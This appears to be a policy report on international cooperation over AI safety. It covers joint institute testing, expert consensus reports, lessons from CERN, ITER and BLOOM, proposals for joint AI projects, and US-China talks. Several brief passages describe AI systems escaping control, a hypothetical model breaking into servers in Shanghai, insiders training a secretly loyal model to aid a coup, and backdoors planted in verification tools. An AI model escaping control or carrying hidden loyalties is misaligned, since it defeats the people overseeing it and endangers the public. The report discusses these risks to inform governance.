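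The members have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts not in a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. The exercise was mainly a rehearsal to see whether institutes trying to run the same test would get comparable results.

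The second exercise examined whether safeguards work outside English. The institutes, led by Singapore, translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Both people and a language model graded the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the network's account of the exercise, reports that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that the automated grader's reliability also varied. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a common rule, since a model could appear safer in Telugu only because the grader misses more harmful answers in that language. The institutes recommended translations that suit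 the local culture and clearer instructions for human graders.

The third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information, using open-weight and closed models. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The reports on the second and third exercises name participants from all ten founding members except the United States.

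Open weights made the multilingual exercise easier because every institute could run the same models without asking the developers. But the institutes have so far produced methods but no rules. None of these exercises set a score that a model must reach, and the network cannot stop a release. National institutes have come closer to affecting a release when they worked in pairs. For example, the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published the weights, though Moonshot was free to ignore the institutes' findings.

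China's absence need not be permanent. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and verification methods may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals, since work on them need not reveal much about either side's best models. Tests for biological weapons are much less suitable because they can expose information that matters to national security. A Chinese institute could join a multilingual exercise on fraud long before it was invited to one on pathogens. Researchers already work together more than their governments do. Since 2017, American researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, and the two countries' scientists also write about AI safety together.

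### What do joint scientific assessments add?

Countries that will not accept a common rule may still accept a common description of the problem. World leaders at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England requested the series that became the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the 2026 edition. Governments nominated an advisory panel, but it gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text. The report makes no policy recommendations. This independence makes it easier for rival governments to take part, since nominating a panel member does not commit them to anything.

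Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated panel members. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but the list of industry reviewers includes no Chinese developer. Chinese scientists did take part, including two senior advisers from Tsinghua University.

The International AI Safety Report is useful mostly because it gives officials a common set of facts. A minister in Nairobi and one in Seoul can start from the same account of what models can do and how sure the experts are. The 2026 edition also records that twelve companies published or updated voluntary safety frameworks in 2025. The companies had other reasons to act, including new laws and summit pledges, so this change in practice doesn't show that the report caused it.

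*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is more specific about what should happen next. Singapore's government convened researchers for the second time in May 2026, and the resulting paper came out in July. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, and a research academy under the Chinese government. The listed affiliations include no US government body and none of the open-weight developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

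The contributors agreed on research priorities but not on policy. They consider managing the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest. They want researchers to test, before a model is released, what it could do if someone retrained it for harm. They also want better data filtering, ways to remove dangerous knowledge permanently, and tools to trace harmful models in circulation. Since prevention will sometimes fail, the 2026 edition adds a main research area on helping society withstand misuse and accidents. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

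Agreeing on research is easier than agreeing on rules. Nearly everyone can support more work on data filtering, including a company that does not intend to delay its next model. A government also gives up little by agreeing, because it can share a list of research priorities without revealing anything about its own systems.

The Consensus may have influenced one developer, Z.ai. Brian Tse and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI helped steer and write the Consensus, and four months later they published the framework with Z.ai that calls for testing models after hostile fine-tuning. The same people thus carried an idea from an international meeting into a document that a leading Chinese developer endorsed. But the idea could also have reached Z.ai without the meeting, through OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

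The Consensus expresses caution about what expert agreement can achieve. It states that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

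## What do international scientific projects show, and would a joint AI project work?

Under common standards and shared research priorities, each developer still builds its own models. Governments could instead build advanced AI together, as they have built particle accelerators and are building a fusion reactor. Supporters hope a joint project would end the race between its members and give safety research time to catch up. Nobody has tried this with a frontier model, so the best evidence comes from large projects in other sciences and from BigScience, a volunteer collaboration that built the language model BLOOM in 2022.

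### Four projects compared

The Human Genome Project worked out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva, and ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France.

| Project | What members shared | Who governed | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project (1990–2003) | DNA sequences, published for anyone to use | The government agencies and British charity that paid for most of it | About $2.7 billion in 1991 prices | Two years early |
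| CERN (since 1954) | Accelerators and published results | A council with one vote per member state | About 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year | Its largest accelerator started three years late |
| ITER (treaty signed in 2006) | Technical knowledge, among seven members | A council of the members | More than €20 billion | Start moved from 2016 to 2034 |
| BigScience (2021–2022) | Weights, code and much of the training data | Working groups that sought consensus | Computing worth about €3 million, plus unpaid work | About a year and a half |

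### The race for the human genome

In 1996 the leaders of the genome project met in Bermuda and agreed to publish every assembled stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters, preferably within a day, and not to patent it. The main funders made this a condition of their grants. The rule was easy to enforce because anyone could check the public database to see whether a laboratory was contributing.

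Two years later Craig Venter founded Celera, a company that promised to finish sooner and more cheaply and planned to sell access to its data. The public project responded by moving its deadline forward and producing a rough draft first, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. Celera had an advantage because it could download the public data every day, while public researchers could not freely reuse Celera's. A closed AI developer has the same advantage over developers that publish their methods. Openness still benefited science as a whole. The economist Heidi Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20% to 30%.

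Competition pushed the public project to publish rougher work than it had planned. This did little harm because researchers could correct the database later, whereas a developer that rushes out an open-weight model cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

The most obvious danger of the genome project was that employers and insurers might use genetic information against people. Its American funders set aside 3% to 5% of their budgets to study such problems. The US Congress banned genetic discrimination in employment and health insurance in 2008 to address this danger, which international cooperation had not solved.

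### Safety at CERN and ITER

Most countries joined CERN because they could not afford large accelerators alone. Even the United States abandoned a bigger one in Texas in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, and later helped pay for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. CERN's members also lose little by sharing. Their founding treaty rules out military work and requires them to make the results public, and findings such as the mass of a particle give no country power over another.

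Before the collider started in 2008, some people feared that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, most of them its own staff, to assess the danger, and outside scientists reviewed their report. The physicists' main argument was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused more energetic collisions on Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. A joint AI laboratory could also have outside scientists review its safety assessments, but it would have no comparable evidence from nature that a new model is safe.

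CERN's way of checking results would be easier to copy. Two teams with different detectors searched separately for the Higgs boson, a long-predicted particle, and both announced in July 2012 that they had found a new particle consistent with it. A single AI project could likewise have rival teams test each other's models.

ITER's members contribute mostly by making parts of the reactor in their own factories. This gives each country's industry useful experience, but parts made on different continents have to fit together, and some did not. Engineers found misshapen joints in sections of the reactor's main chamber and cracks in its cooling pipes. In early 2022, the French nuclear regulator withheld permission to continue assembling the chamber until ITER answered questions about safety, including radiation shielding. It had this power because the members had agreed to put the reactor under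 French nuclear safety rules. A joint AI project on neutral ground might have no regulator able to stop it unless its founders created one.

### How volunteers built BLOOM

BigScience grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two French organisations behind Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. According to *BigScience* by Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), they worried that companies trained most large language models privately, without oversight from other researchers. BigDataWire's *BLOOM large language model breaks down the walled garden* (2022) reports that the French organisations granted the project five million processor hours. Over 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues traced direct contributions to 365 of them. The contributors lived in 38 countries, and the largest group was in the United States.

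The volunteers formed 30 working groups on subjects such as data, law and evaluation. Before going ahead with a decision, they tried to settle the concerns of everyone it affected. The supercomputer was available only at certain times, so the project had fixed deadlines, which were hard to meet while working this way. Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own resources. Two of its employees also managed the programme, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues think it far from certain that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help. An open project with over a thousand participants thus relied heavily on one company.

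BigScience never became a legal entity. Employees of technology companies could therefore join without much paperwork, but the project could not pay its contributors. It also ran out of time to set up an international organisation to govern the training data.

The finished model had 176 billion parameters. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that training took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors. During training, other researchers published evidence that large models needed more training text than people had thought. In response, the team added 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to the planned 341 billion by repeating some of the data. A joint project that takes years to agree on a design would more often have its plans overtaken by new research.

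BLOOM's training data covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, but very unevenly. The figures in *BLOOM* (2024), the journal version of the paper, show that it had more than 5,000 times as much English as Yoruba, a West African language. In translation tests scored out of 100, BLOOM got 37.4 from Swahili into English but only 1.3 from Swahili into Yoruba. Contributors from many countries could get a language included but not make up for the shortage of text in it.

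### Was BLOOM safer?

Working together did not clearly make BLOOM safer. In an independent comparison of English-language performance, it was among the best models for fairness and average for bias, but its output was slightly more toxic than average. It was about as accurate as an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and less accurate than newer models.

BLOOM was also too weak to show how such a group would handle a dangerous model. It solved only 15.5% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt, so it would have been of little use to a hacker. BigScience never had to decide whether to withhold a model, and that decision might have been very hard to reach by consensus.

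BLOOM's main protection against misuse was a licence with 13 restrictions on its use. The restrictions also apply to models made by fine-tuning BLOOM or by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The source code has an ordinary open-source licence without these limits. BigScience later adapted the BLOOM licence for use with any model, as *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released under a similar licence.

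Such a licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it does little to stop anonymous users. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids exploiting or harming children, but people use modified open-weight image generators to make synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### After BLOOM

BigScience's organised work ended with a workshop on 27 May 2022, and Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) announced BLOOM's release on 12 July. The collaboration also produced at least 16 papers and two follow-up projects, BigCode and BigLAM. BigCode, which Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow, published a programming model called StarCoder in 2023. In a survey that only 24 participants answered, almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project, though many wanted more steering and more money. BigScience did not train a successor to BLOOM,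 and companies' models soon far surpassed it. Volunteers had shown they could build one large model, but keeping up with the frontier would have required permanent staff and new computing grants every year.

### Public models in 2025 and 2026

European governments have since paid for more of this work. The Swiss consortium released its model, Apertus, in September 2025 with a grant from the national supercomputing centre, according to *Apertus* (2025). The most important multinational effort is OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 universities, companies and computing centres with a budget of about €37 million, more than half of it from the European Union.

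The consortium released its first model, Prelude 9B, in early December 2026. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes training the model on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 processors of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. Prelude was trained on 27 times as much text as BLOOM, though it has one-nineteenth as many parameters. It covers 36 languages, but about 80% of the text is English.

GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) explains that a laboratory can choose a version of Prelude saved partway through training and look up what was happening at that point. Researchers could use this to find when an unwanted behavior first appeared, which they cannot do with most open-weight models. The consortium was still preparing the data from the final training phase for publication.

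OpenEuroLLM has published less on safety so far. It warns that Prelude is a base model without safety training, and it promised a conversational version "in the next few weeks" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Prelude 9B*). It also chose an ordinary open-source licence with none of BLOOM's restrictions on use. This probably adds little danger, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public and has more than 300 times as many parameters. But that difference in size also means nobody has yet shown whether public, multinational control would make a frontier model safer.

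Prelude closely follows the design of Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A European project meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI therefore benefited from Alibaba's decision to publish it.

### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

The genome project, CERN and ITER mostly shared the costs of research that gave no member a decisive advantage over the others. Frontier AI differs because governments expect it to bring military and economic power. A lead of a few months has not been decisive so far, but a government that thinks such a lead could become decisive has good reason to keep its best models to itself.

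ITER is the closest comparison to AI because a working fusion power plant could be worth a great deal. Its members agreed to share their knowledge when a commercial plant was decades away. As commercial fusion has come to seem nearer, private companies have raised billions of dollars and kept much of their work secret. It seems easier to agree on sharing before anyone expects to profit soon, and people already expect to profit soon from AI.

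These projects also made sharing a condition of joining, which worked because genome laboratories needed grants and physicists needed CERN's accelerators. The leading AI companies can already pay for their own training, so a joint project has little to offer them. Countries without a frontier developer have much more to gain. Governments would probably have to restrict what companies may build outside the project to get the leading ones to join.

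### What would a joint project do?

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different plans. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European research council that would pool resources as CERN does, but The Next Web (2024) found few details. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes an institution whose core mission would be trustworthy AI. It would spend €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, roughly eight or nine times what CERN spends in that time. The think tank followed this with an institutional blueprint, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025).

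Two of its researchers, Pataki and Reddel, also make a commercial case in *EU needs a CERN moment*. They warn that Europe could miss the next technology boom and call the project Europe's best chance of "a seat at the table". A laboratory founded to catch up with American companies could face the same pressure to hurry as they do. Chatham House describes another version, an international research coalition, and notes that no single global institution exists to research safer AI. Such a coalition would not have to build a frontier model.

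*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), makes the strictest proposal. Its consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI using more than a set amount of computation. Cloud companies would have to block larger training runs elsewhere, and members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that refused to join. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 (2023) and build stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal, with a worldwide cap on computing power so that the consortium would not have to race competitors.

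Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run. A common estimate of the computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This gives about 3.9 × 10²³ for BLOOM and 5.5 × 10²³ for Prelude, so MAGIC would allow both. But the limit would have banned the larger version of Apertus, a public Swiss model that was well behind the frontier. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it used about 6.3 × 10²⁴. Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower the limit over time, because better methods let developers build stronger models with less computation.

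The limit would also be too loose, because someone can fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro for hacking with far less computation than the limit allows. In 2023 a ban on large training runs could have kept most dangerous capabilities inside one facility, but open-weight models have since become much more capable than the ones MAGIC was meant to start with.

An option between these extremes is for Western countries to merge their AGI development while China continues separately. Forethought, a research group that studies how societies could handle advanced AI, examined what would happen in this case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The table compares the probable effects of the main proposals with those of distributed development.

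| | European CERN for AI | MAGIC | One Western project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | Could rise, since it adds a developer | Falls if every capable country joins and obeys | Falls within the West; unclear between the US and China |
| Security of weights | One more developer to protect | Isolated facility, but with staff from rival countries | Fewer targets, but a more valuable one |
| Concentration of power | Little change | Very high | High |
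| Single point of failure | No | Yes | Yes, within the West |
| Political feasibility | Mainly a question of money | The US and China must stop their own companies | Washington must merge competing companies |

### Would one project end the race?

In most formal race models, adding a developer raises the risk, which counts against a European laboratory that builds its own frontier models. The laboratory could offset this risk by sharing safety techniques that others adopted. MAGIC would end the race among countries that obeyed the treaty, but a country that secretly broke it could gain a large lead because everyone else would have stopped.

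Forethought expects a single Western project to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and governments could also slow separate companies through regulation. Companies sometimes also compete on safety, for example by examining each other's systems.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If Western companies combined their computing power, they might gain a longer lead, which could let them pause at a dangerous moment. But China could merge its own projects or try harder to steal the West's models. Bureaucracy could also slow the Western project. Even with a long lead, politicians who had founded the project to beat China might find it hard to defend a pause. Forethought's best guess is that the race would intensify.

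People who favour a single project might welcome the bureaucracy, since slower progress leaves more time for safety research. Whether they are right depends on China, because if it kept its pace, a Western project that slowed down would mainly be giving up its lead.

### Could one project keep its weights secure?

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could get the best protection a government can offer. It would also be a more attractive target, and a very large project would have many employees and buildings through which an intruder could get in. Forethought thinks the project's model weights would be harder to steal but that China would put more effort into stealing them, so the overall effect on theft by China is unclear. Criminal groups with fewer resources would be more likely to fail.

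Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to keep its sensitive systems off the internet and to watch its scientists closely. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Keeping secrets would be harder for MAGIC, because it would deliberately recruit people from rival countries.

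They acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that many countries could join the ban while few took part in the most advanced research. Most members would then have to trust work they could not inspect, unlike CERN's members, who can read its results. Those members would depend on the kind of verification that makes arms control difficult.

Distributed development gives thieves more targets, and anyone can download an open-weight model. A central project would therefore protect dangerous capabilities much better if open-weight developers also stopped releasing models that have them. Otherwise, it would protect those capabilities only for the months it took open-weight models to catch up.

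### Who would control it?

The strongest objection to a single project is that its leaders could become too powerful. Competing companies have a reason to expose a rival's misconduct and technical experts who can recognise it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives the rest of the world access, whereas a single project could keep its strongest models for itself. Forethought warns that insiders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, which would make a coup easier, and that fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

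Governments could limit these dangers by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, requiring the project to publish information about its capabilities and risks, and forbidding it from lobbying politicians. But Forethought doubts that these rules would survive once the project became very powerful. The project's managers might ignore them, or the government might repeal them, whereas a competing company would still exist after a policy change. This is the main reason Forethought thinks centralising would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain.

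The danger grows if AI progress becomes extremely fast. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become the world's government in practice. If it did, the membership of its board would matter more than almost any safety rule.

An international project could spread control among governments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how to design one. A Forethought interview on the series discusses Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. Intelsat's members voted largely in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with a share of about 61%. The US government would find such a system easier to accept than CERN's, which gives each country one vote. But smaller members would have little say, and China would have no reason to trust a project that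 the United States controlled.

Distributed development does not guarantee that power stays spread out either. Menlo Ventures estimates that three providers handle 88% of the traffic from American enterprises' applications. If so, a single Western project would replace a few powerful companies rather than many equal ones. Open-weight models reduce dependence on the large providers because a company or ministry can keep using them even if all of those providers cut it off.

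### One failure or many?

A single project could build a mistake into every advanced model. With several developers, outsiders are more likely to notice it. For example, the British team's work on a Chinese model cast doubt on a testing method used by Anthropic. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

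But each additional developer can also cause a disaster. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each developer independently has a 2% chance of building a model that escapes control and does irreversible harm. With ten developers, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

One project would then be safer than all ten even if the lack of outside criticism made it eight times as dangerous as a typical developer. The total would probably be lower than 18%, because real developers use similar methods and copy each other, so their failures are not independent. The case for centralising is therefore strongest for disasters that a single developer can cause and nobody can reverse, while having many developers is more useful for mistakes that people can find and repair.

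### Could governments agree to it?

Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility aside. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first banning large training runs at home, then turning those bans into a treaty. Their precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers could replace those chemicals with others that did much the same job, but nobody has a safer substitute for frontier AI that offers the same advantages. The United States and China would also both have to stop some of their most valuable companies from doing large training runs.

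A single Western project would not need China's consent, but the US government would have to merge companies with different owners and plans. A European CERN for AI would need neither China's consent nor a merger, and its main obstacle is money. It would cost €30 billion or more, at least 800 times as much as OpenEuroLLM.

Time is another obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed the project that became ITER in 1985, and the members signed the treaty 21 years later. Political disputes can also end cooperation. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, though Russia remained a member of ITER. A joint AI project could lose a member over a similar dispute, and that member's scientists would take home what they had learned.

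A research coalition like the one Chatham House describes would be much easier to start, because no country would have to stop its own developers or hand over its best models. It could work on shared tests and tamper resistance while companies and countries kept building. It could not prevent a race, but it would give competing developers safety methods that none of them had to fund alone.

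## Can rival governments agree on AI safety when many developers hold the technology?

A research coalition could give developers better safety methods, but only governments can require developers to use them or forbid a dangerous release. The American and Chinese governments matter most, because their companies build nearly all the leading models. These two governments are rivals, and they would be negotiating over a technology that many other people already have.

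### Why more holders make agreement harder

Each extra party brings its own interests to a negotiation and gives the others someone else to check. If the parties all check each other directly, two parties have one relationship to manage and twelve have 66. A shared inspectorate would save most of this work, but the parties would first have to agree on who runs it. They would also worry about any country outside the agreement, which could overtake them by continuing to develop AI while they held back.

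When more developers hold the technology, governments also have more ways to cheat. A government could stop its companies from training a dangerous model at home but ignore a subsidiary that does so on computers rented abroad. It could also let a supposedly independent group retrain a published model, which takes far less equipment than training a new one and leaves little evidence of who did it.

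No government that signs an agreement controls the model weights that are already public. Even if two governments ordered everyone to delete them, they could not prove that nobody had kept a copy, since the 6 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro fit on one large hard drive.

The spread of open weights rules out some agreements between governments. Rules on how people may use existing weights, for example, would have to reach almost everyone who has a copy. But two governments could still start an agreement on training the next frontier models, because far fewer organisations can build a frontier model than can download one.

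Two governments can still find it hard to agree. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can reveal so much that they put the inspected country at a disadvantage. In AI, an inspector checking how a company trains its models might learn how to train better ones.

### Could similar open models make a deal easier?

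Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States and China would find it easier to agree if both had frontier open-weight models. Most of the capable ones are now Chinese. If the United States proposed joint rules for such models but had none strong enough to be covered, Chinese officials could see the proposal as a pretext for holding back China's industry. If both countries had such models, each would give up something similar, and American promises would be more credible.

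Hedlin therefore wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety criteria. The government could also favour these models in its purchasing, and closed developers could sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs. Hedlin thinks the United States is well placed to make open weights safer, because the country hosts an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and produced 59 significant models in 2025, compared with China's 35. The United States could then share the new safeguards with China.

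This argument has some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. But by then the two countries had built thousands of weapons. Hedlin's plan would similarly put stronger American open-weight models into circulation before any agreement existed, where they would stay if the talks failed. The plan also depends on safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning, which developers do not yet know how to build reliably.

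Open weights would also help negotiators, because each government can test the other's published models without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If both sides promised that their open-weight models would not help make biological weapons, even after fine-tuning, each could check by downloading the other's models and trying to make them help. But they would discover a violation only after release, when nobody could withdraw the model. To prevent one, they would need access before release, which is much more sensitive.

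The symmetry argument is therefore strongest for a two-country agreement on what developers may publish next. It is weaker when third countries are involved, because a French or Indian developer could publish a model that neither the US nor the Chinese government would have allowed, although both governments might then share a reason to object.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating on safety research:

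- The work could make AI more capable everywhere. For example, training models on people's judgements of their answers made them both safer and more useful.
- It could help a rival catch up with the country in the lead.
- It could reveal other secrets. To estimate the damage AI could do to a power grid, researchers might have to tell a rival how the grid works.
- It could give a partner an opportunity for sabotage, such as a chance to insert a backdoor.

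They then consider how serious these risks are in four areas of research.

| Area | What rivals would share | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about a model or data centre | Inspectors may see security systems; a partner may hide a backdoor in the checking tool |
| Protocols | Written procedures based on common knowledge | A country may shape the rules to favour its own companies |
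| Infrastructure | Software and computers for safety research | Partners may use them to build stronger models or tamper with them |
| Evaluation | Ways to test what models can do | Techniques that bring out a model's best performance may also help a rival; some tests contain secrets |

Verification is a promising area for cooperation between rivals because it usually confirms what a developer has already stated. A tool that checks how much computing power a company used does not make anyone's model more capable. Rivals also have a good reason to build such tools together, since neither would trust a tool that the other had built alone. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find backdoors in it.

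Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what all parties already know. They could cover how to assess a model before release or what counts as an AI incident. Governments could agree on an outcome and let each country decide how to reach it. A low-risk protocol can still have little value if it is too vague to change anyone's behaviour.

Evaluation is harder to share, especially on sensitive subjects. A joint test of hacking ability, for example, could show a rival both what to attack and how to get more out of its own model. Bucknall and colleagues tell governments to expect more difficulty with such work, but not to avoid it. They compare only the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits to later research.

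### What Cold War rivals shared

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons, even though the two countries were close to war over Berlin and Cuba.

This is the best precedent for sharing an AI safety technique with a rival. It also qualifies Hedlin's argument, because the United States shared the idea without first negotiating equal commitments. The comparison works best for a technique that developers can understand from a short description. Sharing a technique that takes months of work with a developer's own staff and models would reveal far more.

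The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was meant to build trust in how the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons of TNT, but neither had ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately from a distance. In August, Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada, and in September, American scientists did the same at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

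The two governments compared two methods of measuring the size of an explosion. One used distant instruments to record the tremor. The other used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from one end, and the speed of the crushing showed the size of the explosion. The governments signed a detailed verification protocol in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

The scientists measured the size of an explosion without learning how the bomb worked. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, used the same principle by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. For AI, governments would need a similarly narrow measurement. The amount of computing power used in a training run would suit this better than a model's abilities, because test results depend on who tests the model and how.

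### What governments agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments held one official dialogue on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports. That November, the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official talks then stopped. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the agreement reached in Beijing in May 2026 as a promise to end a two-year freeze.

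| Date in 2026 | Who | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | UN General Assembly | Appoints a 40-member scientific panel on AI | The panel assesses evidence and cannot set rules |
| May | United States and China | Hold a dialogue between governments on AI | Date and agenda |
| June | US government and American companies | A voluntary framework for access before release | Details of the tests |
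| July | 29 founding states | Form the World AI Cooperation Organization | What developers outside its members do |
| September | United States and China | Exchange views on risks and benefits; set up a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident and what follows an alert |
| November | Presidents Trump and Xi | Keep people involved in military decisions that use AI | How either side would check |

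The multilateral steps include many countries but bind them very little. A General Assembly resolution in August 2025 created the UN panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States voted against the panel's membership. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, has 29 founding members, less than a sixth of the UN's membership. It cannot bind American developers unless the United States joins.

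In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for the UN to have the central role in governing AI and also offered to keep talking to the United States. A small group of countries can move faster, but other countries have little reason to follow rules they did not help write.

The American arrangement with companies is voluntary too. A June executive order called for a framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lawfare recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secrecy may protect the tests, but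 it also prevents Beijing from knowing what American developers have agreed to do.

### The US-China incident channel

The May agreement was ambitious but vague. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the US and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". Governments could do this only for closed models, by protecting the weights from theft.

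Bessent discussed trade and AI with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September and called the talks successful, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

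The US and Chinese governments published nearly identical descriptions of their pledge to cooperate on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as expecting the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as expecting it "in November 2026". The White House also wrote "super intelligence" wherever China wrote "AI", because Trump prefers that term. Neither text defines an incident or commits a developer to any safety measure.

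The channel is a modest but potentially useful step. Suppose an experimental model escaped from a laboratory in California and began breaking into servers in Shanghai. A quick American warning could help Chinese engineers stop it and reassure Chinese officials that the attack was an accident. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

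An incident-reporting channel between governments works less well when many people hold the technology, because a government can report only incidents it knows about. If a criminal modifies GLM-5.3 on a private computer and loses control of it, the Chinese government may learn of it after the victims do.

The rules also remain unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account of China's state broadcaster, says Chinese participants hoped to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. They also wanted common grades of risk, so that both sides would mean the same thing by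 a major risk or a serious loss of control.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had taken place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on 24 November as planned for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, but there is no known agreement on testing, risk grades or the rules of the incident channel.

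The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he instead announced that the two leaders had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a person being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

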